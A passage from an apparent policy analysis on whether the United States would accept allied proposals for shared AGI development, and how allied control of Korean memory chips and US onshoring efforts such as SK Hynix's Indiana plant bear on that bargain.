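The United States might refuse. Forethought's January note considers two situations. In one, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and the main attraction is sharing the costs. In the other, they expect AI to improve explosively. The allies would then make more extreme threats, but Washington would also accept much larger losses to get that AI. The author thinks an agreement is more likely in the second situation, but that the first situation is more likely to occur.

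The designs also become harder for Washington to accept as they give allies more power. Belfield's is the easiest to accept, largely because it gives them so little. Forethought's 52 per cent share for the United States is a reasonable compromise on paper. But allies could overrule Washington on the decisions a president would least want to share, such as when to deploy AGI.

Another objection is that allied pressure would push the United States to make its own chips. It is already trying to do that. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reported in December that the Trump administration was threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they produced more in America. Allied pressure would therefore not start this policy, although an open threat would probably bring the policy more money and urgency.

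Even so, progress has been slow. SK Hynix's $4 billion plant in Indiana is not due to mass-produce the company's next generation of high-bandwidth memory until the second half of 2029. The company's subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory factories in New York after struggling to get American permission to ship equipment to its plant in China. If AGI arrives before 2029, the United States will still need Korean memory when it does, whether or not the allies have threatened to withhold it.
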